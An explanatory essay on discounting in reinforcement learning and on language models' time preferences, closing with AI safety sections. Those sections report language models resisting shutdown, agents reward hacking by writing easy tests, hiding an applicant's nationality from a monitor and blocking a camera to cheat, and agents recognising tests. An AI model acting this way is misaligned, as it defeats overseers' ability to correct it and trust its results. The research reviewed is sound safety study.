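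A designer can try to avoid this by raising γ until the best policy is Blackwell optimal, meaning that it stays best for every higher γ. But the γ needed depends on the task. It would be 0.993 with routes of 100 steps instead of five, and the designer usually doesn't know in advance how long rewards will take to arrive. Learning also becomes less stable as γ approaches 1, because each estimate then depends heavily on other uncertain estimates.

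Naik and colleagues' main objection applies to agents that can't represent every policy, which includes any agent in a complicated world. The best policy is usually defined as the one with the highest discounted value from every state. Among the policies a limited agent can represent, there may be no such policy, because one does better from some states and another from others. The designer then has to decide how much each state counts. Counting only the starting states favours the first moments of a task that may run for years. If each state counts in proportion to how often the policy visits it, γ doesn't affect how policies rank, because the weighted value is the policy's average reward divided by 1 − γ. The right-hand route then ranks higher even with γ at 0.5. Naik and colleagues conclude that designers should maximise average reward directly, and point out that methods for doing so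 have existed since 1993.

The paper's title claims too much. Discounted reward from the starting state is a well-defined objective, and a designer who cares more about early rewards may want to maximise it. Many tasks also end naturally, so their total reward is finite without discounting. Average reward has its own weakness, since one-time gains don't affect it. But someone who wants good long-run performance and sets γ to 0.99 out of habit may get an agent with a different goal.

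The difference can be large enough that the agent never finishes its task. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026), which calls discounting "a kind of mathematical hack", gives the example of an agent that starts at position 0 in a corridor and has its goal at position 5. Each step costs 1 at position 0, 2 at position 1 and so on, and the costs stop at the goal. Without discounting, walking to the goal costs 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, while staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever. With γ at 0.9, however, staying costs only 10 in total and walking costs 11.4, so the agent stays. It sets off only if γ is above about 0.916.

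#### A factor that depends on the situation

Pitis asks what kind of discounting a rational agent could have, and starts from seven axioms. The first four are the standard requirements for choosing between gambles. The fifth requires the agent to be indifferent between two policies that always lead to the same behaviour. The sixth, a form of time consistency, requires the agent to rank plans for the next step the same way before and after it acts. The seventh, a mild form of impatience, requires the effect of choices to shrink towards zero as they become more distant.

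From these axioms, Pitis derives a more general version of Bellman's equation:

value of an action = R + Γ × (expected value from the next state)

Both R and the factor Γ can depend on the state and the action. Γ can even exceed 1 for some states and actions, as long as the agent discounts in the long run. This is compatible with Strotz's theorem, which concerns weights that depend only on delay.

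To show why a fixed discount factor may not be enough, Pitis imagines an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down to the next one but never climb back up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle one 0 and staying on the low one 100. Suppose jumping down from the middle path is worth 80 if the agent does it at once and 70 if it waits one step first. From the high path, going down at once is worth 70 and waiting one step first is worth 60.

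If γ is 0.9, a step along the middle path must have a reward of −2, because −2 + 0.9 × 80 = 70. Walking that path forever would then be worth −20. By the same reasoning, a step along the high path has a reward of −3, and walking it forever is worth −30. The correct values are 0 for the middle path and 50 for the high path, so both values are wrong and their order is reversed. No other fixed γ below 1 corrects the order. Letting the factor differ between paths solves the problem. All the values are correct if the middle path has a reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875, and the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5.

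Pitis also proves that a designer can choose rewards so that an agent with a fixed γ gives the best policy its correct value. On the cliff, such an agent correctly goes down at once. But with the same rewards, the agent may rank the other policies wrongly, which matters if it fails to find the best one.

#### Combining goals with different factors

An agent often serves several goals or several people, and these may call for different discount rates. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes an agent that chooses each day between work, with a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor γ of 0.9, and play, with a reward of 0.5 and a γ of 0.5. The agent adds the two discounted totals.

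| Plan | Total value on the first day |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the same table applies, so it plays again and ends up following the worst of the four plans. The agent discounts each goal exponentially, but not their sum, just as averaging discount rates of 1% and 5% gave Weitzman's official a rate that fell with delay.

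Pitis proves that this problem is general. Suppose that each goal satisfies the axioms and affects the combined ranking, and that two options tie in the combined ranking whenever they tie under every goal. If the goals can have different discount factors, the combined ranking cannot also satisfy the axioms unless the rewards depend on what has already happened.

The agent can avoid this problem by recording how much it has already discounted each goal, which takes only one extra number per goal. Discounted to the first day, playing that day gains 0.5 and gives up 0.3 of work. Playing on the second day gains only 0.25 and gives up 0.27, so the agent works instead. However, play, the more steeply discounted goal, soon loses nearly all its influence. After ten days, it has less than 0.3% of its original weight relative to work. If the two goals belonged to two people who shared a household robot,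 the less patient person might object.

### How patience affects exploration

A low γ makes an agent less sensitive to errors caused by scarce data, but also less willing to collect more. Tannira and Bettencourt illustrate this with a *bandit problem* that has two options. The safe option always pays F. The risky option either always pays 1, with probability ψ, or always pays nothing, so one try reveals which.

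Taking the safe option forever is worth F/(1 − γ). If the agent tries the risky one, there is a chance ψ that it can collect 1 at every step from now on. Otherwise it gets nothing this time and then returns to the safe option. The two choices are equally good when

F = ψ/(1 − γ + γψ)

This value of F is the risky option's *Gittins index*. The agent should try the risky option if the safe one's reward is below the index.

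| γ | Index with a 10% chance of being good | Index with a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

A higher discount factor γ makes an agent more willing to explore. Suppose a safe option pays 0.8 per step, and an untried option has a 10% chance of paying 1 per step and otherwise pays nothing. With γ at 0.9, staying with the safe option is worth 8 and trying the other is worth about 7.5, so the agent stays. With γ at 0.99, the values are 80 and 81.3, so the agent explores. A failed try loses 0.8 once, while a success gains an extra 0.2 at every later step, and only the more patient agent gives those later steps enough weight. The untried option is worth trying against a safe payoff of up to 0.53 when γ is 0.9, and up to 0.92 when γ is 0.99. For similar reasons, γ affects how much an agent gains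 from keeping other options open, which matters for safety.

The formula assumes that a single try shows how good an option is. If payoffs are noisy, the agent has to decide after each try whether to try again. Exploration also doesn't always depend on patience, since engineers can make an agent try random actions whatever its γ.

### Teaching language models to reason briefly

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far and each new token is an action. For mathematics problems, the reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the discount factor γ is 1, the expected reward is the model's accuracy, so a correct answer after 5,000 tokens gets the same reward as one after 500. This kind of training can make answers longer,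 and every extra token takes time and computing power.

Ayoub and colleagues instead multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ to the power K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises accuracy and then, among the equally accurate policies, minimises the average length of a correct answer. The proof uses an approximation for the discounted reward when γ is near 1:

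p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Here p is the accuracy and L is the average length of a correct answer. As γ approaches 1, the term with L shrinks towards zero, so length affects the choice only between policies with the same p. The theorem assumes a finite set of policies and a limit on answer length. It applies to the best policy in the set, which training may not find.

Their training method applies the discount as narrowly as possible. It doesn't discount the separate reward for correct formatting or count the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on grade-school problems fell by between half a point and one point, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers. To stop the model from suddenly learning to give up early, they also penalise it for moving too far from a recent copy of itself. They let the discounted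 models make more attempts where necessary, since shorter answers provide less text to learn from. They lower γ as far as they can without reducing accuracy during training.

The table gives some of their results.

| Model and test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Average tokens without | Average tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
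| Llama 3 8B, grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, competition problems (MATH) | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, competition problems (MATH) | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AMC 2023 contest | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 contest | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, olympiad problems | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter across all the tests, and accuracy hardly changed on the larger tests. A handful of answers could account for Phi-4's gains on the two contests, because each contest has only a few dozen problems. The models are also small and old by current standards, and their responses were short to begin with, so a model that reasons for tens of thousands of tokens may not see the same reduction in length.

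#### When brevity reduces accuracy

The theorem holds only if γ is close enough to 1, and that can be very close indeed. Suppose a model can either reason for 1,000 tokens and be right 80% of the time, or reason for 2,000 and be right 90% of the time. Training favours the shorter method if

0.8 × γ¹⁰⁰⁰ > 0.9 × γ²⁰⁰⁰

This holds whenever γ is below about 0.99988. At that value, the effective horizon is around 8,500 tokens, more than four times the length of the longer answer, so a designer who only made sure that the horizon covered the whole answer would still lose accuracy.

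| γ | 80% accuracy in 1,000 tokens | 90% accuracy in 2,000 tokens | Better-rewarded method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | Longer |
| 0.9999 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Longer |
| 0.9998 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Shorter |
| 0.999 | 0.29 | 0.12 | Shorter |

The threshold also depends on the length of the problem. If the two methods took 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, γ would have to be above 0.999988. Ayoub and colleagues point out that a single γ can work for every problem in a finite collection, but the most demanding problem determines how close to 1 it must be. A developer who chose γ on grade-school arithmetic could train a model to stop too soon on research mathematics. When Ayoub and colleagues trained another small model with a range of discount factors, lower ones shortened its answers but could also make it less accurate.

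A small fixed penalty for each reasoning token has nearly the same effect as a γ just below 1, so it carries the same risk. If the penalty is too large, the model gets more reward by guessing early.

### Discounting that is not exponential

Engineers can also train agents with hyperbolic weights, as William Fedus and colleagues did in 2019 by averaging exponential ones. The weight 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all values of γ between 0 and 1. An agent can therefore learn the value of each action for several discount factors and average the results, much as Sozou averaged over possible hazards.

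Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, object that this agent restarts its average at every step. However long it has been running, it gives the next step half the weight of the current one, so it repeatedly abandons its plans. Schultheis and colleagues had made the same criticism in 2022. Moghimi and colleagues' own agent tracks time and continues to use the weights each date had at the start. By the tenth step, the following step counts for 10/11 as much as the current one. The parts of the average with a low γ have faded by then, so the agent is more patient. Any two dates keep the same relative weight throughout, so the agent meets Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time consistency.

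Moghimi and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 Atari video games, training each agent three times on 40 million frames per game. The time-consistent agent did better in 39 games, with a median improvement of 18%. Giving the other agent the time as an input did not close the gap. Both agents used the same hyperbolic weights, so the experiment supports sticking to a plan but doesn't show that hyperbolic discounting is better than exponential. They consider exponential discounting adequate for long tasks in which stable learning matters most.

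Hyperbolic weights also bring back the problem of infinite sums. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a constant reward has no finite value if the task never ends. Moghimi and colleagues deal with this by capping the discount factor between neighbouring steps at a fixed value below 1. Once the factor reaches that cap, the agent discounts exponentially.

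## How patient are today's language models?

The discount factor γ that engineers set during training applies to steps or tokens, not days or years, so it doesn't show whether a finished language model will choose $100 now or $110 next year. Researchers test this by asking the model questions, usually ones that economists and psychologists wrote for people.

### How researchers measure patience

Researchers usually ask a model to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They repeat the question with different sums and delays, find where the model's choice switches, and fit a discount function to those points. If a model chooses $100 now over $104 in a year but not over $106, its discount rate for money over that year is about 5%.

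Psychologists often use a set of 27 such choices that Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. The standard way to score it, given in *Stress hormones predict hyperbolic time-discount rates six months later in adults* (2011), is to estimate k in the hyperbolic weight 1/(1 + kD), where D is the delay in days. A higher k means less patience. One question offers $20 today or $55 in a week. Someone with a k of 0.25 a day would value the two equally, so anyone who takes the $20 has a higher k. A reward loses half its value after 1/k days, which is 100 days for a k of 0.01.

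Such answers reveal little about pure time preference, because even a perfectly patient agent has reason to discount money at the interest rate. A model that turns down $104 and accepts $106 may be comparing each offer with the interest on a savings account.

A language model may also be imitating people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki et al., 2025) reproduces a conversation in which a model had repeatedly chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and an earlier sum that fell from 20 cents to 13. When the user asked how it knew its answers, the model replied that they came from "a model of common human decision-making" and that it had estimated a switching point from research on people. This is weak evidence of how it chose, because a model can invent such an explanation afterwards. But many experiments on discounting have been published, and a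 model trained on them could reproduce their results without having any time preference of its own.

### Early models looked impatient

Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, estimated that GPT-4 discounted money at roughly 170% to 220% a year. At those rates, a dollar received in a year is worth 31 to 37 cents today. The rate was lower in languages whose grammar marks the future only weakly. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered the rate, to between 120% and 150%.

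Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, offered nine models $1,000 after a delay of between one month and 50 years, or a smaller sum now. They asked each question 100 times to find the immediate sum that a model would take half the time. Six models failed a basic test of competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2.1, for example, chose $0 now over some money later. GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro passed, and all three discounted more steeply than the people in a 1991 experiment with the same design. A hyperbolic curve fitted the two OpenAI models' answers almost perfectly but explained only 57% of the variation in Gemini's. Ross and colleagues could not rule out that the models had memorised the original studies.

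In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and larger sums up to five years later. A hyperbolic curve fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while an exponential one fitted poorly. Across several models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the curve, because a hyperbolic discounter can still be very impatient. One with a k of 0.3 a day, for example, would take $20 today over $55 next week. Mazeika and colleagues also left out of the main analysis any model whose answers gave no consistent curve, so the result describes only models whose answers were more consistent.

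### Newer models ask for ordinary interest rates

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose, on behalf of a user, between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. The researchers tried between 30 and 140 sums for most delays, asked every question 20 times, and swapped the order of the options in half the trials. They found the interest rate that best matched each model's choices. A *reliability* score of 1 means a single rate explains every choice.

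The rates ran from 3.8% a year for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, far below the early estimates for GPT-4. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, and newer models tended to score higher. When the prompt stated an interest rate to follow, nearly all the models that Fish and colleagues tested applied it correctly more than 90% of the time. So the models can do the arithmetic, which makes it more likely that they do some of it unprompted.

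| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |

GPT-5's answers are consistent with both exponential discounting at about 5% a year and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discount rate that starts at 5.4% a year still averages 4.8% over five years, so delays of this length are too short to distinguish the two curves when discounting is this mild.

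Gemini 3 Pro's discount rate falls too fast for a simple hyperbola, which would start at 24.8% and still imply about 16% over five years. Fish and colleagues suggest that the model allows for the inconvenience of waiting. This explanation fits well, since a constant rate of 9% plus a one-off charge of $1.30 would produce rates of about 24%, 11%, 10% and 9%. In one trial, the model turned down $105 in a month, citing the risk of non-payment and the mental load of keeping track of a small debt. An agent that discounts exponentially and adds a fixed charge for inconvenience can therefore look hyperbolic. The same may be true of GPT-4o, whose rate halves after the first month and then hardly changes.

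For six of the models, Fish and colleagues also added one of 36 user names to the prompt. The choice of model accounted for 97.9% of the variation in the rates, and the name accounted for almost none. But adding a name is a much smaller change than rewording the question.

### The same model, patient and impatient

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave Kirby's questionnaire to a version of Claude, a version of Gemini, and two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. All four models had a discount rate, k, below 0.005 a day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At the human rate, a reward loses half its value in 77 days. Claude and Gemini had a k of 0.0016, at which a reward takes 625 days to lose half its value.

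They then tested the Qwen models more closely by changing the later sum in each of the 27 questions until the answer switched, going up to 20 times the immediate sum. Qwen3-4B switched its answer on 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018 a day. At that rate, a reward loses half its value in 56 days, compared with 400 days on the ordinary questionnaire. However, k varied enormously between questions, reaching 0.66 a day. Qwen3-8B switched its answer on only eight questions.

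Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, worse. It switched its choice on only ten questions, because it kept taking the immediate sum whatever the alternative. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week. When the later sum was $85, it mentioned inflation as a reason not to wait. In another case the model, playing a heroin user, wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then answered "later". The written reasoning is therefore a poor guide to why the model chose as it did.

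The heroin-user role also gives the best evidence of imitation. Real heroin users discount about twice as steeply as other people. Qwen3-8B, reasoning step by step in that role, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions and wrote about its recovery and building better habits. It even chose $54 in 117 days over $54 today, as practice in impulse control. It seems to have imitated how people write about overcoming addiction rather than how heroin users choose.

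#### Rewards that would arrive too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, so a model that chose the larger sum had failed to account for the deadline, however patient it was.

Their main model, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first, chose the undeliverable sum about half the time. It mostly chose whichever option came first. With a two-year deadline, swapping the order of the options changed its answer every time. Larger models did far better. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and several others chose the deliverable sum in 95–100% of cases.

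Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a rule of thumb, because the models always choose the earlier sum when the deadline is under ten years away and nearly always choose the later one when it is exactly ten. But a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years, because the larger sum can't be delivered sooner. Better evidence for a rule of thumb is that the order of the options affected the smaller Claude models' answers when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

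Order mattered even more for some models when there was no deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the ten-year sum 94% of the time when the prompt listed it second, but only 17% when it came first. Its average of 55% therefore mostly reflects a tendency to choose the second option rather than moderate patience. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 took the later sum about nine times out of ten, whatever the order. GPT-5.4 also responded to the size of the later sum, choosing $100,000 63% of the time and $300,000 every time.

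#### Changing patience from inside

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the layers that affect these choices in their main Qwen model. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity whether a text was about the short or the long term. It was most accurate at layer 26 of 36, at 99.2%. They also copied activity from one run of the model into another to see which parts changed the answer. Across several methods, the component they identified most consistently was the attention mechanism in layer 24, which moves information between positions in the text.

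The model's activity orders deadlines from seconds to centuries. At the end of the user's message, this activity does not yet distinguish cases where the model will choose the earlier sum from cases where it will choose the later one, but it clearly does a few tokens later, just before the reply begins. So the model has fairly detailed information about time but often uses it poorly.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then added a "long-term" direction to the model's activity. At layer 22, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. When they asked what a team in difficulty should focus on, the altered model wrote about resilience and shared purpose. Pushing the opposite way produced text about immediate communication and deadlines. The effect was weaker at layer 26, even though the information was easiest to read there. Stronger pushes made the text incoherent.

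These tests show that the direction affects whether the model favours long-term or short-term answers, but not that it gives the model a stable discount rate, which the model lacked to begin with. The same layers also carry information about errors in a chain of reasoning, so they are not specific to patience.

### Why the answers conflict

The table converts some of these measurements into the delay that halves a reward.

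| Who chose, and how | Fitted rate | Reward halves after |
|---|---|---|
| People, Kirby's questionnaire | k = 0.013 a day | 77 days |
| Qwen3-4B, same questionnaire | k = 0.0025 a day | 400 days |
| Qwen3-4B, later sum adjusted until it switched | median k = 0.018 a day | 56 days |
| GPT-4, without step-by-step reasoning | 170–220% a year | 7–8 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, choosing for a user | 11.3% a year | 6 years |
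| GPT-5, choosing for a user | 4.9% a year | 14 years |

Some of the disagreement comes from the human benchmark. GPT-4's discount rate of 200% a year is high, but the people who answered Kirby's questionnaire were even less patient. They were choosing between sums of less than $100, and people usually discount small sums more steeply than large ones. Ross and colleagues compared their models with people who chose between sums of up to $1,000. The same model can therefore look more patient than people in one study and less patient in another.

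A more serious problem is that some models have no discount rate to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) describes an experiment with later sums of about $25, $55 and $85. A consistent chooser should take the later sum more often as the premium for waiting rises, and less often as the delay grows. The fitted choices of most models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern. A curve-fitting program will still return a value of k for such answers, but that value will depend heavily on which questions the researcher asked.

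The high reliability scores in *EconEvals* show that this is not true of every model. Those scores come mostly from recent commercial models, which explained their reasoning and chose on a user's behalf. These models seem to have a stable way of answering this kind of question. Nearly all the experiments use money, so it is unknown whether the same rate would appear in a question about exercise or a research project.

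Wording can still matter a lot in models from 2026. In *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, He, Goethals and colleagues (2026) asked five models how much a user should receive for waiting an extra hour for an appointment. They used three wordings of the question and placed the user in each of 193 countries. Under two of the wordings, Mistral Large 3's answers averaged $9 to $18, depending on the continent. Under the third, it rejected every offer up to the $25 limit for every country.

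| Model | Average for users in Africa | Average for users in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $2.30 | $6.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $8.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $20.70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $18.50 |

This is patience in the everyday sense and has little to do with discounting. At a discount rate of 10% a year, delaying a $100 appointment by an hour reduces its value by about a tenth of a cent. The models' answers mostly reflect the monetary value of the user's time. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a country's average income explained more than 80% of the variation in the answers, while measures of its people's patience explained less than 30%.

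### Stated patience and conduct

A model that recommends waiting for $106 may still plan badly when it has to act. For example, language models that bargained under stated discount factors took longer to agree than those factors justified.

Fish and colleagues also gave models long tasks, which allow a rough comparison. In one, the model has 100 attempts to find the best way to spend a budget on equipment. It doesn't know how good each product is, so it has to learn by trying different combinations. As in the bandit problem, a more patient agent should be more willing to explore.

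Among four reasoning models, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the most patient answers about money, with an implied interest rate of 3.9%, but it explored less than GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on the two harder versions of the task. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the least patient answers, with a rate of 11.3%, but planned best, reaching 99.6% of the best possible result on the hardest version, compared with 61% for o4-mini. In a separate pricing task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview anticipated market changes that GPT-5 mostly missed. Four models are too few to show that patient answers go with poor planning, but these results don't support using such answers to predict how a model will plan.

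Poor exploration does not necessarily come from impatience either. Fish and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Pro that it had 100 attempts and that only its best one would count, so a failed experiment would not lower its score. Even an agent with a steep discount rate should have tried more combinations under these rules. The model explored more on the hardest version of the task but less on the middle one, and its results did not improve.

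## Should AI agents be built to look only a short way ahead?

A model's answers about money are a poor guide to how it will plan, so a designer might prefer to directly limit how far ahead it plans, as some AI safety researchers recommend. An agent that cares about the distant future has reason to acquire resources it can use later, such as money and computing power, and to stop people from switching it off. An agent that cares only about its next few steps has less to gain from either.

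### Why far-sighted agents keep their options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) expressed this reasoning mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, where the agent stays forever. The right path leads to a junction, from which the agent can go to any of three end states and stay there. Each state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution.

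An agent that maximises its long-run average reward goes to the best of the four end states. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent goes right three times in four. An agent with a γ of zero counts only the next step, so it compares the left end state with the junction. The two are equally likely to have the higher reward, so the agent goes right half the time.

The cases in between can be calculated if the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, the junction is then worth 1/2 and the best of the three end states 3/4, so the right path is worth (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 per step, which simplifies to 1/2 + γ/4. This is also the chance that the right path beats the left one. The table adds a version with 99 end states on the right and another in which the agent needs 20 steps, instead of one, to get from the junction to the three end states.

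| γ | Three end states | 99 end states | Three end states, 20 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 63% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 94% | 53% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 99% | 70% |
| 1 | 75% | 99% | 75% |

If the left path stands for being switched off, a far-sighted agent will usually avoid it, whatever its goal. Discounting greatly weakens this tendency when the other options are far away, but hardly at all when they are close.

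The theorem starts from any assignment of rewards to states, random or not, and covers every way of rearranging them. Whenever the left end state has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of an end state on the right makes the right path better, so the right path is better in at least as many arrangements as the left. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities, so under most reward functions an agent that maximises average reward should avoid the ghosts.

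#### From optimal agents to trained ones

Turner and colleagues assume a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Their result about shutdown also assumes that the agent maximises average reward. They only conjecture that agents with a γ slightly below 1 would gather resources at other agents' expense. By "most reward functions" they mean most rearrangements of a reward function, each counted equally, whereas designers try to choose good rewards. Keeping options open can also be harmless, since the same reasoning implies that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase.

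Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extended the results to many suboptimal ways of making decisions, provided that changing some setting can redirect them towards different outcomes. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar considered trained agents, assuming that training fixes an agent's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that the agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits this behaviour. They described new situations in which most of those reward functions favour avoiding shutdown if γ is high enough.

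In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never encountered one. He seems right, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a trained system is to resist being switched off. It does show what an agent would tend to do if its training had taught it nothing relevant.

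Some trained systems resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply or why the shutdown was happening. A model does not need to look far ahead to finish a short list of problems, so a shorter horizon probably would not have made much difference.

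An agent that looks further ahead will give up more to stay switched on. Thornley (2024) proves this in *The Shutdown Problem* for agents that meet certain conditions. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit per step, and people will switch it off after ten steps unless it disables the switch now. Disabling the switch is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ) to the agent, where γ is its discount factor. That is 0.002 units if γ is 0.5, 3.5 if it is 0.9, and 90 if it is 0.99. An agent that would rather be switched off will also give up more to make that happen if it is patient. But Thornley points out that an agent needs some patience to be useful, so designers cannot simply remove it.

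### Training on approval instead of outcomes

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the benefits of long plans without training agents to pursue distant rewards. They are concerned with *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Reward hacking is hardest to detect when it takes several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end strengthens all the earlier actions that led to it, including any that set up the hack.

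Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval in effect sets γ to zero. The agent's reward for each action is its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. The overseer must judge this without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured score was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests. The setting is somewhat artificial because the researchers had first told the model to program badly so that training had something to improve.

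In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had made nationality predict the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and an automatic monitor did not detect this. With MONA, the model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality. The monitor's penalty probably did not teach the model to hide the information, because the model also hid it when the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning nationality.

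The third setting was a simple grid in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The further ahead the agent optimised, the more often it did this. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the published data for one version of the experiment to confirm that agents cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA.

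#### Where the approval comes from

The overseer's approval must not depend on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model complete each application and used the resulting score as the approval. The trained model learned to pass the nationality to the copy through its tone, and the cheating returned.

Approval also has to be informative enough to learn from. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the camera task with a program that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer. Heath notes that an agent failing at nearly everything has little chance to cheat. The run also lasted only 1,536 training steps instead of about a million, so it is weak evidence about what a learned overseer could achieve.

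Even when the overseer judges well, MONA rules out strategies that people cannot understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes a single step, and the agent still gains by misleading its overseer about the present action. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes they thought people could still catch and correct. They meant it for much more capable systems.

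### Legal limits on long-term planning

Developers may not adopt a short horizon voluntarily if they expect it to reduce performance. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes making the limit a legal requirement. It focuses on *long-term planning agents*, which choose between plans by how well each serves a goal over a long period. If such an agent pursues reward, it has an incentive to take control away from people who might at some point withhold that reward.

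Testing may not reveal whether an agent would escape human control. An agent given a real opportunity to escape might succeed, and a capable agent may recognise a fake opportunity as a test and behave well. Cohen and colleagues therefore want to prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, place strict controls on the resources needed to build them, and require developers to report relevant work.

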